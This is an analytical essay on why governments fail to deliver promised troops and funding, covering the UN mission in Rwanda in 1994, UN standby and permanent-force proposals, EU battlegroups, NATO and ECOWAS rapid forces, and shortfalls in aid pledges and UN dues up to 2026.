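The UN already had a mission in Rwanda, UNAMIR, which the Council had created in October 1993 to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and a rebel movement, the Rwandese Patriotic Front (RPF). The UN team that surveyed the country beforehand estimated that the mission needed 4,500 troops. UN officials did not expect the Council to approve so many. The United States had suggested a symbolic presence of 100, and even France, which wanted a mission, thought 1,000 would be enough. The officials cut the request to 2,548 before the Council saw it. A 1999 independent United Nations inquiry found that the troops who went were also badly short of training and equipment. UNAMIR asked for 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight, of which five were roadworthy.

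On 6 April 1994, the presidents of Rwanda and Burundi died in a plane crash. Over roughly the next 100 days, Hutu extremists organised the murder of about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Belgium, which had supplied the strongest contingent, decided within a week to withdraw it and pressed the Council to end the whole mission. On 21 April, the Council voted unanimously to reduce UNAMIR to about 270 people.

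On 29 April, Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider. By then, the UN estimated that about 200,000 people had died. The discussions made no progress for several days. He wanted African governments to act, but before offering troops they wanted to know the size and cost of the force and who would provide the logistics. On 17 May, the Council raised UNAMIR's authorised strength to 5,500.

The next day, Boutros-Ghali wrote to a number of African heads of state asking for troops. His special representative travelled to African capitals, and the head of the Organization of African Unity helped with the search. A few African governments were willing to contribute if others provided the equipment and money. According to Boutros-Ghali's *Supplement to An Agenda for Peace*, which Abraszewski and colleagues cite, 19 governments had by then promised to keep troops on standby, but none of them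 agreed to take part.

On 19 June, UNAMIR still had only 503 troops. Boutros-Ghali told the Council that the first reinforcements could deploy in early July at the earliest, and suggested that it consider a French offer to lead a separate operation. The Council authorised the French operation on 22 June. By 18 July, the RPF had won control of the country outside the French zone, and the genocide was ending. UNAMIR had 550 troops on 25 July, according to the United Nations inquiry, and did not reach full strength until several months later. On 27 July, the Council met to discuss Boutros-Ghali's latest report on standby arrangements (United Nations, 1994).

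After ten weeks, the UN had 10 per cent of the troops the Council had authorised. Even that figure overstates the response, because it includes soldiers from Ghana and Tunisia who had stayed throughout the genocide. Yet none of the 19 governments had broken a binding promise, because a standby pledge left each free to refuse.

The 19 governments probably did not refuse independently. If each had had an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would refuse would have been about 1.4 per cent. Either each government was very unlikely to help from the start, or they refused for common reasons, and the inquiry's findings suggest both. Pakistani and American peacekeepers had died in Somalia the year before, and governments had become wary of risks on UN missions. Many of the people the inquiry interviewed also remarked that Rwanda had no strategic importance to other countries.

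A lack of soldiers was probably not the main problem. The 19 governments had listed troops as available, and France and Senegal offered to mount their own operation while UNAMIR was still waiting for reinforcements.

### Whether prompt troops would have stopped the killing

Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded UNAMIR, has maintained that about 5,000 well-equipped troops could have prevented most of the killing if they had come promptly. The political scientist Alan Kuperman doubts this, mainly because the killing was so fast. He argues that much of it would have been over before a force of that size could reach Rwanda from abroad.

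Their disagreement depends partly on when people died. If the UN's estimate of 200,000 deaths by the end of April was right, three-quarters of the victims were still alive then, and a force arriving in early May could have saved many of them. But the UN had few people in Rwanda to count the dead. If 400,000 people had already died, for example, only half of the victims were still alive, and more would have died each day while the force landed and spread out across the country.

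Kuperman's objection applies to troops coming from abroad, so it has much less force against the United Nations inquiry's claim that 2,500 peacekeepers "should have been able to stop or at least limit" the massacres when they began. UNAMIR was roughly that size on paper and was already in the country. But it had little ammunition, and most of its units had drinking water for only a day or two. Its orders were also cautious. On 11 January, Dallaire told headquarters that an informant had described a hidden store of weapons and said that a militia could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. Dallaire planned to act within 36 hours. Headquarters instead told him to insist that the Rwandan gendarmerie recover the weapons, under UN supervision. A mission with the 4,500 troops that the survey team had wanted, proper equipment and permission to act might have saved many lives without emergency reinforcements.

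Firmer promises from the 19 governments would also not have helped until the Council asked for their troops. The Council first voted to shrink the mission, and asked for more troops 41 days after the plane crash. Even a quick response could have come too late. If the current readiness register's 60-day limit for top-level units had applied to the requests that Boutros-Ghali sent on 18 May, the troops could still have been at home on 17 July without missing their deadline. A day later, the RPF controlled almost the whole country.

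But the timing of the call and the supply of troops were connected. UN officials had reduced their request in 1993 because they expected the Council to refuse a larger one. In April 1994, Nigeria told the Council that the group of non-aligned states would have preferred to reinforce UNAMIR but could not support doing so because the political will was lacking. When officials expect refusals, they ask for less, so a delivery rate may miss the worst effects of unreliable promises. If the Council had kept the mission at 270 and governments had supplied all 270, the rate would have been 100 per cent.

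### Longer lists and better preparation

After Rwanda, the UN kept the standby system and tried to improve it. By May 1995, governments had offered about 72,000 personnel. Jordan and Denmark had signed formal memoranda on their contributions, and another 39 countries had said they were willing to take part. But Abraszewski and colleagues warned that the arrangements offered "no guarantee" that troops would come for a particular operation or arrive in time. Four years later, the UN inquiry welcomed the system as an attempt to address the troop shortage but made the same criticism, because each government still had to decide whether to send its troops.

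A headcount also overstates what the UN receives. Some contingents arrived without equipment, so the UN had to find it and train them to use it. UN inspectors calculated that troops on a six-month tour typically spent one month settling in and another preparing to leave. A thousand soldiers on such tours therefore did the work of about 667. On one-year tours they would have done the work of about 833, 25 per cent more, and the UN would have paid for half as many journeys. But the contributing governments controlled the length of tours, and most preferred six months. Some relied on conscripts who served for less than a year, and others had to pay soldiers more for a longer tour.

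To remedy the lack of preparation, Denmark proposed that a group of countries whose forces could already work together form a complete brigade, with its own equipment, and hold it at high readiness for the UN, rather than have the UN assemble unrelated units from a list. The result was the Standby High-Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG). Joint preparation makes it easier for governments to deliver promised forces, but does little about their other reasons for refusing, such as the risk of casualties. Because the brigade consisted of national units, the UN still needed the consent of the governments that owned them.

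In 1994, the UN had little assurance that a listed unit was fit to deploy. Visits and equipment lists under the current register, the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System, now give the UN a much better idea of what will arrive, but it still needs the contributing government's consent before a unit can go.

### Proposals for a permanent UN force

The UN would not need such consent if it employed the soldiers itself. The first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, suggested something similar in 1948, and Boutros-Ghali returned to the idea after Rwanda, proposing a rapid reaction force as a strategic reserve for the Council. The Dutch government worked out a fairly detailed proposal for a full-time UN brigade whose members the UN would recruit individually. The Council could send it to a country where a crisis was about to break out or where people needed urgent humanitarian help, or use it to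 fill the gap between the decision to create a mission and the arrival of ordinary peacekeepers. The Netherlands put the initial cost at $250 million to $300 million a year, which UN members would share on the same scale as other peacekeeping costs.

When Abraszewski and colleagues reviewed the idea of a permanent UN brigade in 1995, member states had not settled how large it should be, where it would be based, who would command it or who would pay for it. Cost was a serious difficulty because members already owed the UN more than $1 billion for peacekeeping, and a permanent brigade needs wages and equipment even in years when the Security Council does not use it. The Netherlands itself treated the brigade as a long-term objective.

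Some also worried that the UN would be hiring mercenaries. In response, the Dutch proposed that national governments act as intermediaries between the UN and the applicants, as they already did when the UN recruited military officers for its headquarters. But this would give governments back some influence, because a government that disliked the force could presumably decline to put candidates forward.

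The Congressional Research Service's *A U.N. Rapid Reaction Force?* (1995) pointed out that Congress might have less say over peacekeeping if the UN had its own troops. The US government could still veto any deployment, but this would protect the president's influence better than that of Congress, which would no longer have an American contingent to withhold. Most other governments have no veto, so they would be paying for a force whose use they could not prevent.

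The same report raised the question of whether the UN would rely on American aircraft and ships to move the brigade. Few countries can carry thousands of soldiers and their vehicles across the world at short notice. If the UN did not buy or hire its own transport, it would have its own soldiers but still need a government to move them, and that government could refuse for any of the reasons it might have refused to send troops.

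The strongest argument for a UN brigade is that the Security Council could send it without first asking governments for troops. In May 1994, the Council could have sent such a brigade to Rwanda on the day it voted, and no government would have had to risk its own contingent. The Council might also have voted sooner if it had known that troops were available. But its members could still have disagreed about whether to intervene, as they did that April, when several doubted that a peacekeeping force could do any good.

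A single brigade would also have been too small to run every mission, so the Dutch plan used it to hold the ground until national contingents arrived. The plan still depended on governments sending those contingents. If the Council had sent a UN brigade to Rwanda on 17 May, it would still have been waiting for most of its replacements at the end of July, and the Council would have had no UN brigade left to send to another crisis.

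## Forces held ready in turn: the European Union, NATO and the African Union

Under a rota, states take turns, usually for six months or a year, keeping a named unit trained, equipped and ready to leave within days. This is a middle option between a list of units that might be available and a permanent international brigade. The institution knows which unit it would get, and no government has to keep soldiers on standby indefinitely.

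### The European Union's battlegroups

In June 2004, the European Union (EU) decided to create battlegroups of about 1,500 troops, each able to deploy within five to ten days. Up to two would be on standby at any time, for six months each. A "framework nation" leads each battlegroup and must ensure that the group has a headquarters, an infantry battalion and logistics. According to *EU Battlegroups*, a brief from the EU's security research institute (EUISS), 22 member states and Norway made preliminary commitments for a total of 13 battlegroups. The system became fully operational in January 2007, but the EU has never deployed a battlegroup.

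*From EU battlegroups to Rapid Deployment Capacity* (Meyer, van Osch and Reykers, 2024) examines why, using 13 interviews with current and former officials, unpublished memos and one author's experience in the EU's military structures. It traces the battlegroup design to Operation Artemis in 2003, when 12 member states under French leadership sent 1,800 troops to the Democratic Republic of the Congo for three months, until a larger UN force took over. Unofficial papers from 2004 treated 1,500 troops as the minimum for such missions. They also called for more than two battlegroups on standby, in case a government vetoed the use of its troops or two crises coincided. Governments instead made 1,500 troops and two battlegroups the maximum.

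Since 2012, governments have repeatedly left gaps in the rota. Internal EU documents from June 2022 showed one of the two battlegroups missing for the second half of 2022, all of 2024 and the second half of 2025, and both missing for the second half of 2023. If the other periods were full, governments had promised 8 of the 14 battlegroups due between July 2022 and December 2025, or 57 per cent. They still had time to fill some of the gaps, but they were promising only to keep forces ready, which costs much less than deploying them.

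### When the EU might have sent one

In late 2008, the UN asked the EU for military support for its peacekeepers in the Congo. *Fit for what?*, a paper on the case, points out that the EU's official documents present support for the UN as a primary concern. According to Bruxelles2 (2015), a news site on European defence, a former UN peacekeeping official later recalled that a battlegroup had been seriously considered but never came. The EU had modelled the battlegroups on an operation in the same country, so it is hard to believe that they were simply the wrong kind of force.

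EUISS (2017) also lists proposals to use battlegroups in Chad in 2008 and South Sudan in 2010. For Chad, the EU put together a separate operation, possibly because governments were reluctant to use a rapid reaction force for an operation they had time to plan. EUISS records this reluctance as a general objection.

In 2011, governments considered using the EU's Swedish-led Nordic battlegroup to evacuate Europeans and other foreigners from Libya. The battlegroup was ready, but Bruxelles2 reports that the question of costs greatly hindered its deployment. Sweden then detached the battlegroup's fighter aircraft, which were ready because of the rota, and sent them within days to NATO's air operation over Libya as a national contribution.

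When France intervened in Mali in 2013, it apparently did not want a multinational force, and the states whose EU battlegroup was on duty were not eager to go. Later that year, military planners proposed sending a battlegroup to help French troops in the Central African Republic. Britain was leading the battlegroup on duty at the time (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). EU ambassadors discussed the idea, but a spokesperson said there was no concrete proposal (Bruxelles2, *European battlegroups*, 2013). In 2014, the EU instead sent a force assembled separately.

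Reykers (2016), in *No supply without demand*, used documents and interviews to study the responses to crises in Libya, Mali and the Central African Republic. He found that once a rapid response became urgent, those who initiated the interventions did not consider the EU battlegroups. This finding and the reports of serious discussion in Brussels can both be true, because officials can discuss an option at length after the governments organising an intervention have already decided to do without it.

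### The vote, the bill and the fit

All EU member states must agree before a battlegroup can deploy. Once they have agreed, the states on duty cannot opt out, according to the book chapter *EU Battlegroups*. In that respect their commitment is firmer than a UN standby pledge. But the states on duty also vote, so they can block a deployment before they are obliged to take part.

Unanimity is hard to reach even when most governments are willing. If each of 27 governments had an independent 98 per cent chance of agreeing, all of them would agree only 58 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent each, the figure falls to 25 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments bargain and influence one another. In the three crises Reykers studied, the initiators had passed over the battlegroups before a vote could block their use. The voting rule may still have mattered, because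 a government in a hurry has little reason to propose something it expects others to veto.

The second obstacle is that the states on duty pay most of an operation's costs. According to EUISS, members jointly paid 10 to 15 per cent, while Meyer and colleagues put the share at roughly 5 to 10 per cent before the latest reforms. Suppose an operation costs €100 million, one state supplies the whole battlegroup, and members share 10 per cent of the cost according to national income. A state with 4 per cent of the EU's income would pay €90.4 million if it was on duty and €0.4 million if it was not. If members shared the full cost, it would pay €4 million either way.

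Under the rota, what a state pays therefore depends on when a crisis occurs. A state can avoid the risk by not volunteering for a turn, and a state already on duty has a reason to delay deployment until its turn ends. Some governments objected to sharing costs more widely. Germany did not want to pay a larger share based on its national income, and Britain complained that it would pay twice, for its own troops and for the common costs.

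The third obstacle was that a battlegroup consisted mainly of infantry and did not suit every crisis. Supporting units, such as helicopters and transport aircraft, were often not trained to the same standard or held at the same readiness. An evacuation by sea or a long stabilisation mission would have needed more than a battlegroup could offer. But Meyer and colleagues found that governments with a battlegroup on duty also used poor fit as an excuse, citing military problems that they could have fixed.

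Meyer and colleagues conclude that the main cause was political. Most members regarded the crises in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and the Central African Republic as French problems rather than European ones. Someone else usually acted, so not deploying had few immediate consequences. Governments also rarely criticised one another for refusing, because they feared damaging EU unity. In terms of the delivery rule (a state delivers if B + P > C), the states on duty had little to gain by going, risked almost no penalty for refusing and faced a large bill if they went.

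This explanation is persuasive, although it relies heavily on confidential accounts from insiders. It also suggests that changing the voting rule alone would achieve little. If a majority could order reluctant states to deploy and pay, those states would probably stop volunteering for the rota. Sharing costs would remove one reason to refuse, but the danger to soldiers and the lack of a national interest would remain. Sweden's deployment of aircraft shows that a state on duty may pay when it wants to take part, although sending aircraft is less dangerous than sending infantry.

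### The Rapid Deployment Capacity

In August 2021, the United States led a chaotic evacuation from Kabul. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, complained that Europeans had been unable to send 6,000 soldiers to secure the airport, and called for a new force of 5,000. Meyer and colleagues doubt that Kabul was ever a realistic mission for the EU, but the episode helped Borrell win support for reform. EU governments agreed in March 2022 to create the Rapid Deployment Capacity, and the EU declared it operational on 20 May 2025 (European External Action Service, *Common Security and Defence Policy*, 2025).

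| Feature | Original battlegroups | Rapid Deployment Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,500 troops each, with up to two on standby | Up to 5,000 troops in all |
| Composition | An infantry battalion and its support | Battlegroups plus land, air, sea, space and cyber units, chosen to suit the mission |
| Standby period | Six months | Twelve months by default |
| Planning | Broad tasks that governments interpreted differently | Agreed scenarios, beginning with evacuation and early stabilisation |
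| Costs paid jointly | Roughly 5–10% | Roughly 10–15% |
| Decision to deploy | Unanimous | Unanimous |

The reform is best at making the force fit the task. Planners can add ships or aircraft to a battlegroup, and agreed scenarios make it easier to see what the battlegroup lacks. Longer turns also mean fewer handovers. Germany led the 2025 battlegroup, with 17 member states contributing troops, and Spain and Portugal were due to supply the core of the 2026 one. Eurocorps, a multinational military headquarters in Strasbourg, has agreed to command the force in the field from 2025 to 2027, so the headquarters no longer has to change with every turn (Eurocorps, 2025).

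The change in funding is smaller. In the €100 million example, raising the joint share from 10 to 15 per cent would cut the cost to the state on duty from €90.4 million to €85.6 million. Members agreed a financial framework for the force in November 2024. But Meyer and colleagues warn that governments worry most about costs they cannot plan for, such as transport, ammunition and lost equipment. When they wrote, wider joint funding still needed unanimous approval for each operation, and military aid to Ukraine was putting pressure on the same fund.

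Article 44 of the EU treaty allows the EU to entrust a mission to a smaller group of willing states, which can then run it with more freedom. This is a limited way around the reluctance of other members, because all members must still approve the mission at the start, so any of them can veto it.

The EU does not appear to have deployed the force by late 2026. The EEAS's June factsheet, *European Union Rapid Deployment Capacity* (2026), lists four live exercises and no operation. General Seán Clancy, chair of the EU's Military Committee, said in April that governments were increasingly considering using the force, according to Infobae's *¿Hasta dónde llegan las ambiciones militares de la Unión Europea?* (2026). He added that it was for logistical support and stabilisation, not for fighting the Russian army. Eighteen months without a deployment is too short to call the reform a failure, but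 governments have not yet shown that they will bear the costs of a real operation.

### NATO's response forces

NATO also had a rota, the NATO Response Force, which allies agreed to create in 2002. They struggled to fill it, particularly while many had troops in Afghanistan. Meyer and colleagues do not count NATO's use of rapid reaction forces in crises as a success either. But NATO first activated parts of the force for collective defence on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and some of the troops went to Romania.

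NATO also decides by consensus, and countries that send troops normally pay for them, yet it did deploy troops. This suggests that unanimity and national funding need not prevent a deployment when members see a serious threat to themselves. In February 2022, every ally had an interest in deterring Russia from attacking NATO territory, and a government that refused to help would have weakened an alliance its own defence depended on. The deployment was also less demanding than a combat mission, because the troops went to a friendly country that wanted them and did not enter the war in Ukraine.

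American power probably helped too. An essay on E-IR, an international relations website, argues that the EU has no member large enough to supply much of a distant operation itself or powerful enough to make the others contribute. The United States has often played that role in NATO. One activation cannot show how much each of these conditions mattered, and it is weak evidence of whether allies would send the same troops into heavy fighting.

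In 2024, NATO replaced the Response Force with the Allied Reaction Force. Reports of its size conflict. РБК-Україна's *Німеччина приймає Steadfast Dart-2026*, a Ukrainian news report citing the German armed forces, puts the force at up to 20,000 troops, deployable within ten days. The Bulgarian report *НАТО стартира най-голямото си военно учение в Балтийско море за 2026 г* (2026) puts it at up to 40,000, deployable in the same time, and adds that NATO's governing council decides whether to activate it. About 10,000 personnel from 11 countries took part in the force's exercise in Central Europe in January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO forces mobilised in Central Europe as pact tests rapid deployment* (2026).

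Apart from a small number of jointly owned aircraft, NATO still depends on units that governments can take back. By October 2026, the United States had declared that many of its units would no longer be available to the pool of forces assigned to Europe's defence. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian research centre ICDS, reports that European allies and Canada had offered more of their own units, including replacements for almost 90 per cent of the withdrawn air defence capability. Because the United States gave notice before any attack, the allies had a chance to find substitutes, which they would not have had if it had refused to send the units once an attack began.

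NATO also keeps multinational battlegroups in nine countries on its eastern flank. These troops are already in place, so NATO does not need to ask governments to send them after an attack begins. Governments with troops there would find it harder to stay out of the fighting, but they also have to pay to keep soldiers abroad in peacetime.

### The African Standby Force and ECOWAS

The African Union planned its African Standby Force as a set of brigades, each organised by a regional body, and declared it fully operational in 2016, but has still not used it regularly. In October 2026, allAfrica (2026) reported that the African Union and the regional bodies had signed a memorandum dividing responsibility for preparing, commanding and deploying the force. They were therefore still settling basic questions of command ten years after the union declared the force ready. Some of its equipment lies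 unused at a depot in Douala, Cameroon.

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) runs the West African part of the force. Its members sent troops to Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea-Bissau in the 1990s, and to Côte d'Ivoire in the early 2000s, before it had a standby force. ECOWAS has discussed replacing those arrangements since 2004. According to Premium Times' *How ECOWAS can make its new counter-terrorism force effective*, members have lacked the money and political will to do so, and have announced several times that they would activate the force without following through.

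Niger was the most prominent case. After soldiers overthrew the president in July 2023, ECOWAS leaders threatened to use force, and in August they ordered the standby force to be activated to restore constitutional order, but they never sent it. The troops would probably have had to fight Niger's army, and Mali and Burkina Faso, both under military governments, had sided with the coup leaders. All three countries later left ECOWAS, so it lost potential contributors in the region where it most needed troops against jihadist groups.

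ECOWAS called for troops much faster after the attempted coup in Benin on 7 December 2025. Its chair consulted leaders on the Mediation and Security Council and ordered troops from Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana to deploy immediately (Ulebor, *ECOWAS deploys troops to Benin to uphold constitutional order*, 2025). But Benin's interior minister had already announced that the army had foiled the coup (Modern Ghana, *We're ready to support Benin in protecting its democracy*, 2025). The troops would be supporting a friendly government and an army that was largely in control, whereas in Niger they would have faced a hostile army. The order shows that ECOWAS can decide quickly, but not that its members would accept heavy losses in a fight.

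ECOWAS's plans against jihadist groups have moved more slowly. In August 2025, it announced a force of 260,000 with an annual budget of $2.5 billion, and promised to deploy 1,650 troops in 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *‘Daring Regional Effort’: ECOWAS To Activate Counterterrorism Force*. In February 2026, its military chiefs agreed that a brigade of 1,650, less than 1 per cent of the announced 260,000, would form the core of the force. The troops would wait in their own countries. At the same meeting, the chiefs discussed mobilising an initial 2,000 soldiers by the end of the year (TRT World's *West African defence leaders move to mobilise regional anti-terror force*).

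By August, ECOWAS was planning to deploy the force in 2027. In November, it set a deadline of December 2027, according to Head Topics' *ECOWAS Sets December 2027 Target for Regional Anti-Terrorism Force*. If all 1,650 troops arrive by then, ECOWAS will have delivered 100 per cent of the force by the new deadline but none of it by the original one, so an analyst who looks only at the latest deadline would miss the delay.

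Preparation has been uneven. allAfrica's *West Africa* (2026) reports that equipment donated by China sat in an Abuja barracks for a long time because the ECOWAS depot in Sierra Leone was not ready. ECOWAS now inspects the units that members have promised. In July 2026, its inspectors praised a motorised company in Guinea (ECOWAS, 2026). In November, they found that Nigerian units had useful capabilities but needed better medical support, communications, maintenance and logistics (ECOWAS, 2026). Like the UN's checks on listed units, these inspections do not test whether a government would release a unit for a dangerous mission.

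### Whether training justifies a force that stays at home

Supporters of the EU battlegroups argue that the groups have been useful even though they have never been deployed. According to Major and Mölling (2011), one of governments' two aims in 2004 was to encourage members to modernise their armies and make them easier to deploy abroad. Soldiers who prepare together for a turn on standby learn common procedures, and their governments discover which radios or vehicles are incompatible. These skills remain useful in NATO or UN operations.

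There is some evidence for this. Sweden had fighter aircraft ready for Libya in 2011 partly because they were on standby with the Nordic battlegroup. The EU's June 2026 exercise in Spain involved 2,500 soldiers from 13 member states and included practice in moving troops across Europe (EEAS, *LIVEX26*, 2026). Meyer and colleagues accept that the battlegroups improved military cooperation, but argue that such secondary benefits cannot make up for the battlegroups' failure at their main purpose.

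Armies might have made some of these improvements without the rota, since most EU members also belong to NATO, which runs its own exercises, and many served together in Afghanistan. Much of the benefit of training goes to the army that takes part, so governments that valued it highly should have been keen to take their turns. The gaps in the rota suggest that many did not think the training was worth the cost of months on standby.

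Governments can also hold joint exercises without a rota. Keeping a unit on standby afterwards adds expense and makes the unit hard to use elsewhere, so it only makes sense if the unit might be used or if its readiness deters someone. Deterrence is a plausible benefit for NATO, whose likely opponent can watch its exercises and count its troops. It is less plausible for the battlegroups, because a militia in central Africa has little reason to fear a force that the EU has never deployed.

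## Money promised to aid and UN bodies: voluntary pledges and assessed dues

International bodies raise most of their money from governments through voluntary pledges and assessed contributions. Governments have fallen far behind on both in recent years, even though keeping these promises, unlike military ones, puts no soldiers in danger. The legal duty to pay assessed contributions does make some difference to what happens after a government falls behind.

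### The 0.7 per cent target

In October 1970, the UN General Assembly adopted a target for official development assistance (ODA), the government grants and cheap loans that help poorer countries develop. It called on rich countries to use their "best efforts" to give 0.7 per cent of their national product by the middle of the decade. The target created no legal duty, and the United States never accepted it.

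Donors have never collectively reached the target of 0.7 per cent of national income. In 2025, the members of the Development Assistance Committee, the main group of donor governments, gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Only Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark exceeded 0.7 per cent. If every member had given 0.7 per cent, the total would have been about $470 billion.

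Britain shows that putting an aid target into domestic law can do little to secure it. Parliament wrote the target into law in 2015, but the government cut spending to 0.5 per cent in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would fall to 0.3 per cent by 2027. It could do this because the law only requires ministers to explain a missed target to Parliament, and no court can order them to spend the money.

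### The fall in aid since 2025

Aid fell by 23.1 per cent in real terms in 2025, the largest annual drop on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9 per cent, which accounted for three-quarters of the total fall. Germany, France, Britain and Japan also gave less. This was the first time the five largest donors had all made cuts in the same year, so an organisation that had spread its risk across all five would still have lost money from each.

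A recession did not cause the fall, since the donors' economies grew by 1.7 per cent in 2025. Aid rose by 4.0 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic shrank those economies by 4.1 per cent, and it also rose during the oil shocks of the 1970s. A planner relying on that history would have expected aid to hold up in downturns, and would have missed the risk that several governments might decide at once to spend the money on defence or on reducing their deficits.

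OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, to 0.23 per cent of national income, and to 0.21 per cent by 2028. These figures use a slightly different measure, on which the 2025 ratio was 0.25 per cent. The forecast also shows that the new cuts are a choice, since aid would have grown by 1.4 per cent in 2026 if donors had kept giving the same share of their income as in 2025.

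Recipients that depend on one or two donors have the least protection. The OECD expects health aid to fall by 46.6 per cent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and by 53.5 per cent in Uganda between 2024 and 2026. Both countries had an Ebola outbreak when the OECD published the forecast.

### From announcement to payment

A voluntary pledge usually depends on several further decisions before the money is paid. In 2014, President Obama's administration promised $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. But a president cannot spend money that Congress has not approved, and each later administration decides whether to ask for the next instalment. If a government promised $3 billion in four equal yearly payments and a new government stopped after two, the fund would lose $1.5 billion without anyone breaking a law. A government can also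 stop supporting the fund's purpose. Infobae's *Marco Rubio pidió una reforma de la ONU y cuestionó el gasto* (2026) reports that in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN climate convention, the treaty that the fund serves.

Some funds try to make voluntary money more predictable by holding a replenishment, a round every few years in which donors pledge for a fixed period. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria asked for $18 billion in its latest round. At the summit in November 2025, donors promised $11.34 billion, or 63 per cent of the request. That percentage doesn't measure how much of the promised money donors have paid. Most of the pledged money will fall due over the next few years.

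In the previous round, in 2022, donors pledged about $15.7 billion, and the fund planned its grants on that basis. In mid-2025, it cut $1.43 billion from grants it had already agreed with countries, because it could no longer count on donors to pay everything they had pledged. The clinics and ministries relying on those grants therefore carried the risk, although they had no say in whether donors paid.

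*Predictability of Aid* (2008), by Oya Celasun and Jan Walliser, compares what donors committed in ordinary aid with what they disbursed. In sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2005, the two differed by an average of more than 3 per cent of the recipient's national output a year, a very large error for a poor country's finance ministry. But the figure counts years in which donors paid more than they had committed as well as years in which they paid less, so it measures unpredictability more than broken promises. Some of the gap may also come from projects that donors commit to in one year and pay for over several.

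Donors' budget plans are an unreliable guide to what they will give. According to Franczak and Abrar (2026), in *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process*, the OECD projected that aid would fall by 9 to 18 per cent in 2025. It fell by 23.1 per cent. For its latest forecast, the OECD asked all 34 donors for their plans, and 23 answered. It filled the gaps with official announcements or assumed that a government would keep giving the same share of its income. It also assumes that governments will spend everything they have budgeted, so the forecast will be too high if any quietly spend less.

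A new pledge can also draw attention away from an older debt. In December 2025, the Trump administration promised $2 billion for UN humanitarian relief, which The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026) calls a fraction of what the United States used to give. The administration had paid none of that year's regular UN dues. Devex's *US funding pledge insufficient to avert UN financial woes* notes that within weeks of the pledge the Secretary-General was warning of financial collapse, because relief money cannot pay the salaries and running costs that dues cover.

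### What members owe under the UN Charter

Under Article 17 of the Charter, UN members bear the organisation's expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". The Assembly adopts a budget and a scale that sets each member's share, mainly according to national income. The United States pays the maximum share of the regular budget, 22 per cent, and China pays 20 per cent. Peacekeeping has a separate budget and scale, under which the permanent members of the Security Council pay larger shares.

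The only penalty for unpaid dues is in Article 19 of the UN Charter. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. The member keeps any seat and vote it has on the Security Council.

A state can stay permanently behind on its dues without incurring the penalty. Suppose it owes $100 million every year, pays nothing in the first year and pays $1 million in the second. It enters the third year owing $199 million and keeps its vote. It must then pay $100 million each year to stay below the limit, so the UN eventually receives all of the state's dues, but about two years late. The state's delivery rate is zero because the rate counts only money that arrives by the due date.

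The limits of Article 19 first became clear in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union and France refused to pay for the UN peacekeeping operation in the Congo. The Soviet Union also refused to pay for the one in the Middle East. Both argued that the Assembly could not bill members for such operations. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs counted as "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17. In its July 1962 advisory opinion, *Certain Expenses*, the court said by nine votes to five that they did.

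The two governments still did not pay after the court established what they owed. By 1964, the Soviet Union was more than two years behind, and the United States insisted that it should lose its vote. Other members feared that enforcing the debt would make the Soviet Union walk out of the UN. To avoid settling the question, the Assembly went through almost its whole 1964–65 session without a formal vote. In August 1965, the United States dropped its demand, but reserved the right to refuse payments itself if it had strong reasons.

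### How the United States withholds its dues

The United States has since used unpaid dues to bargain. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration withheld money and the country began paying later in the year. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* traces today's delayed payments to that decision. In 1994, Congress capped the US share of peacekeeping costs at 25 per cent. The UN did not accept the cap and kept billing the United States at a higher rate, so the difference became a debt.

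The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations System Funding* describes how Congress linked payment of both current dues and arrears to UN reform in the 1990s. A 1999 law offered to pay $926 million of the arrears in stages if the UN met a list of conditions, including a reduction in US dues. In December 2000, the General Assembly lowered the maximum share of the regular budget that any member could be charged from 25 per cent to 22 per cent. The UN recovered much of the debt, but other members had to pay more every year afterwards, and the United States had learned that withholding dues could work.

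The peacekeeping cap still adds to the debt. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) puts the current US assessment at 26.15 per cent. On a peacekeeping budget of $5.1 billion, the 1.15-point gap between the assessment and the cap comes to about $59 million a year. US peacekeeping arrears had reached $2.95 billion by the end of September 2026, so the current gap accounts for little of their recent growth. Infobae reports that the United States paid only about half of its peacekeeping bill in 2025, which is a much larger cause.

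### The cash crisis of 2025 and 2026

The UN cannot borrow from banks, so when dues arrive late it spends its small reserves and slows its payments. By October 2025, it had used up all of its Working Capital Fund, its main reserve for covering late dues, and expected to start on its next reserve. After that, it would have only the cash left over from closed war crimes tribunals, according to the United Nations (2025) record of a briefing by its management chief, Catherine Pollard.

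The UN had collected 76.7 per cent of its 2025 regular-budget dues by the end of that year, according to Massoud (2026) in *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'*. In late January 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote to all members that the UN faced "imminent financial collapse" and that its regular-budget cash could run out by July. He wrote that this crisis differed from earlier ones because governments had formally announced that they would not pay some of their dues. A UN official told reporters that the organisation might have to close its New York headquarters by August.

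| Date | Unpaid dues to the regular budget | Situation |
|---|---:|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $1.87 billion | The United States owed about $1.5 billion of this |
| 31 December 2025 | About $1.57 billion | More than double the sum a year earlier |
| 30 April 2026 | About $2.8 billion | The UN had sent out its bills for 2026, and many members had not yet paid |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.46 billion | The United States and China had made large payments that month |

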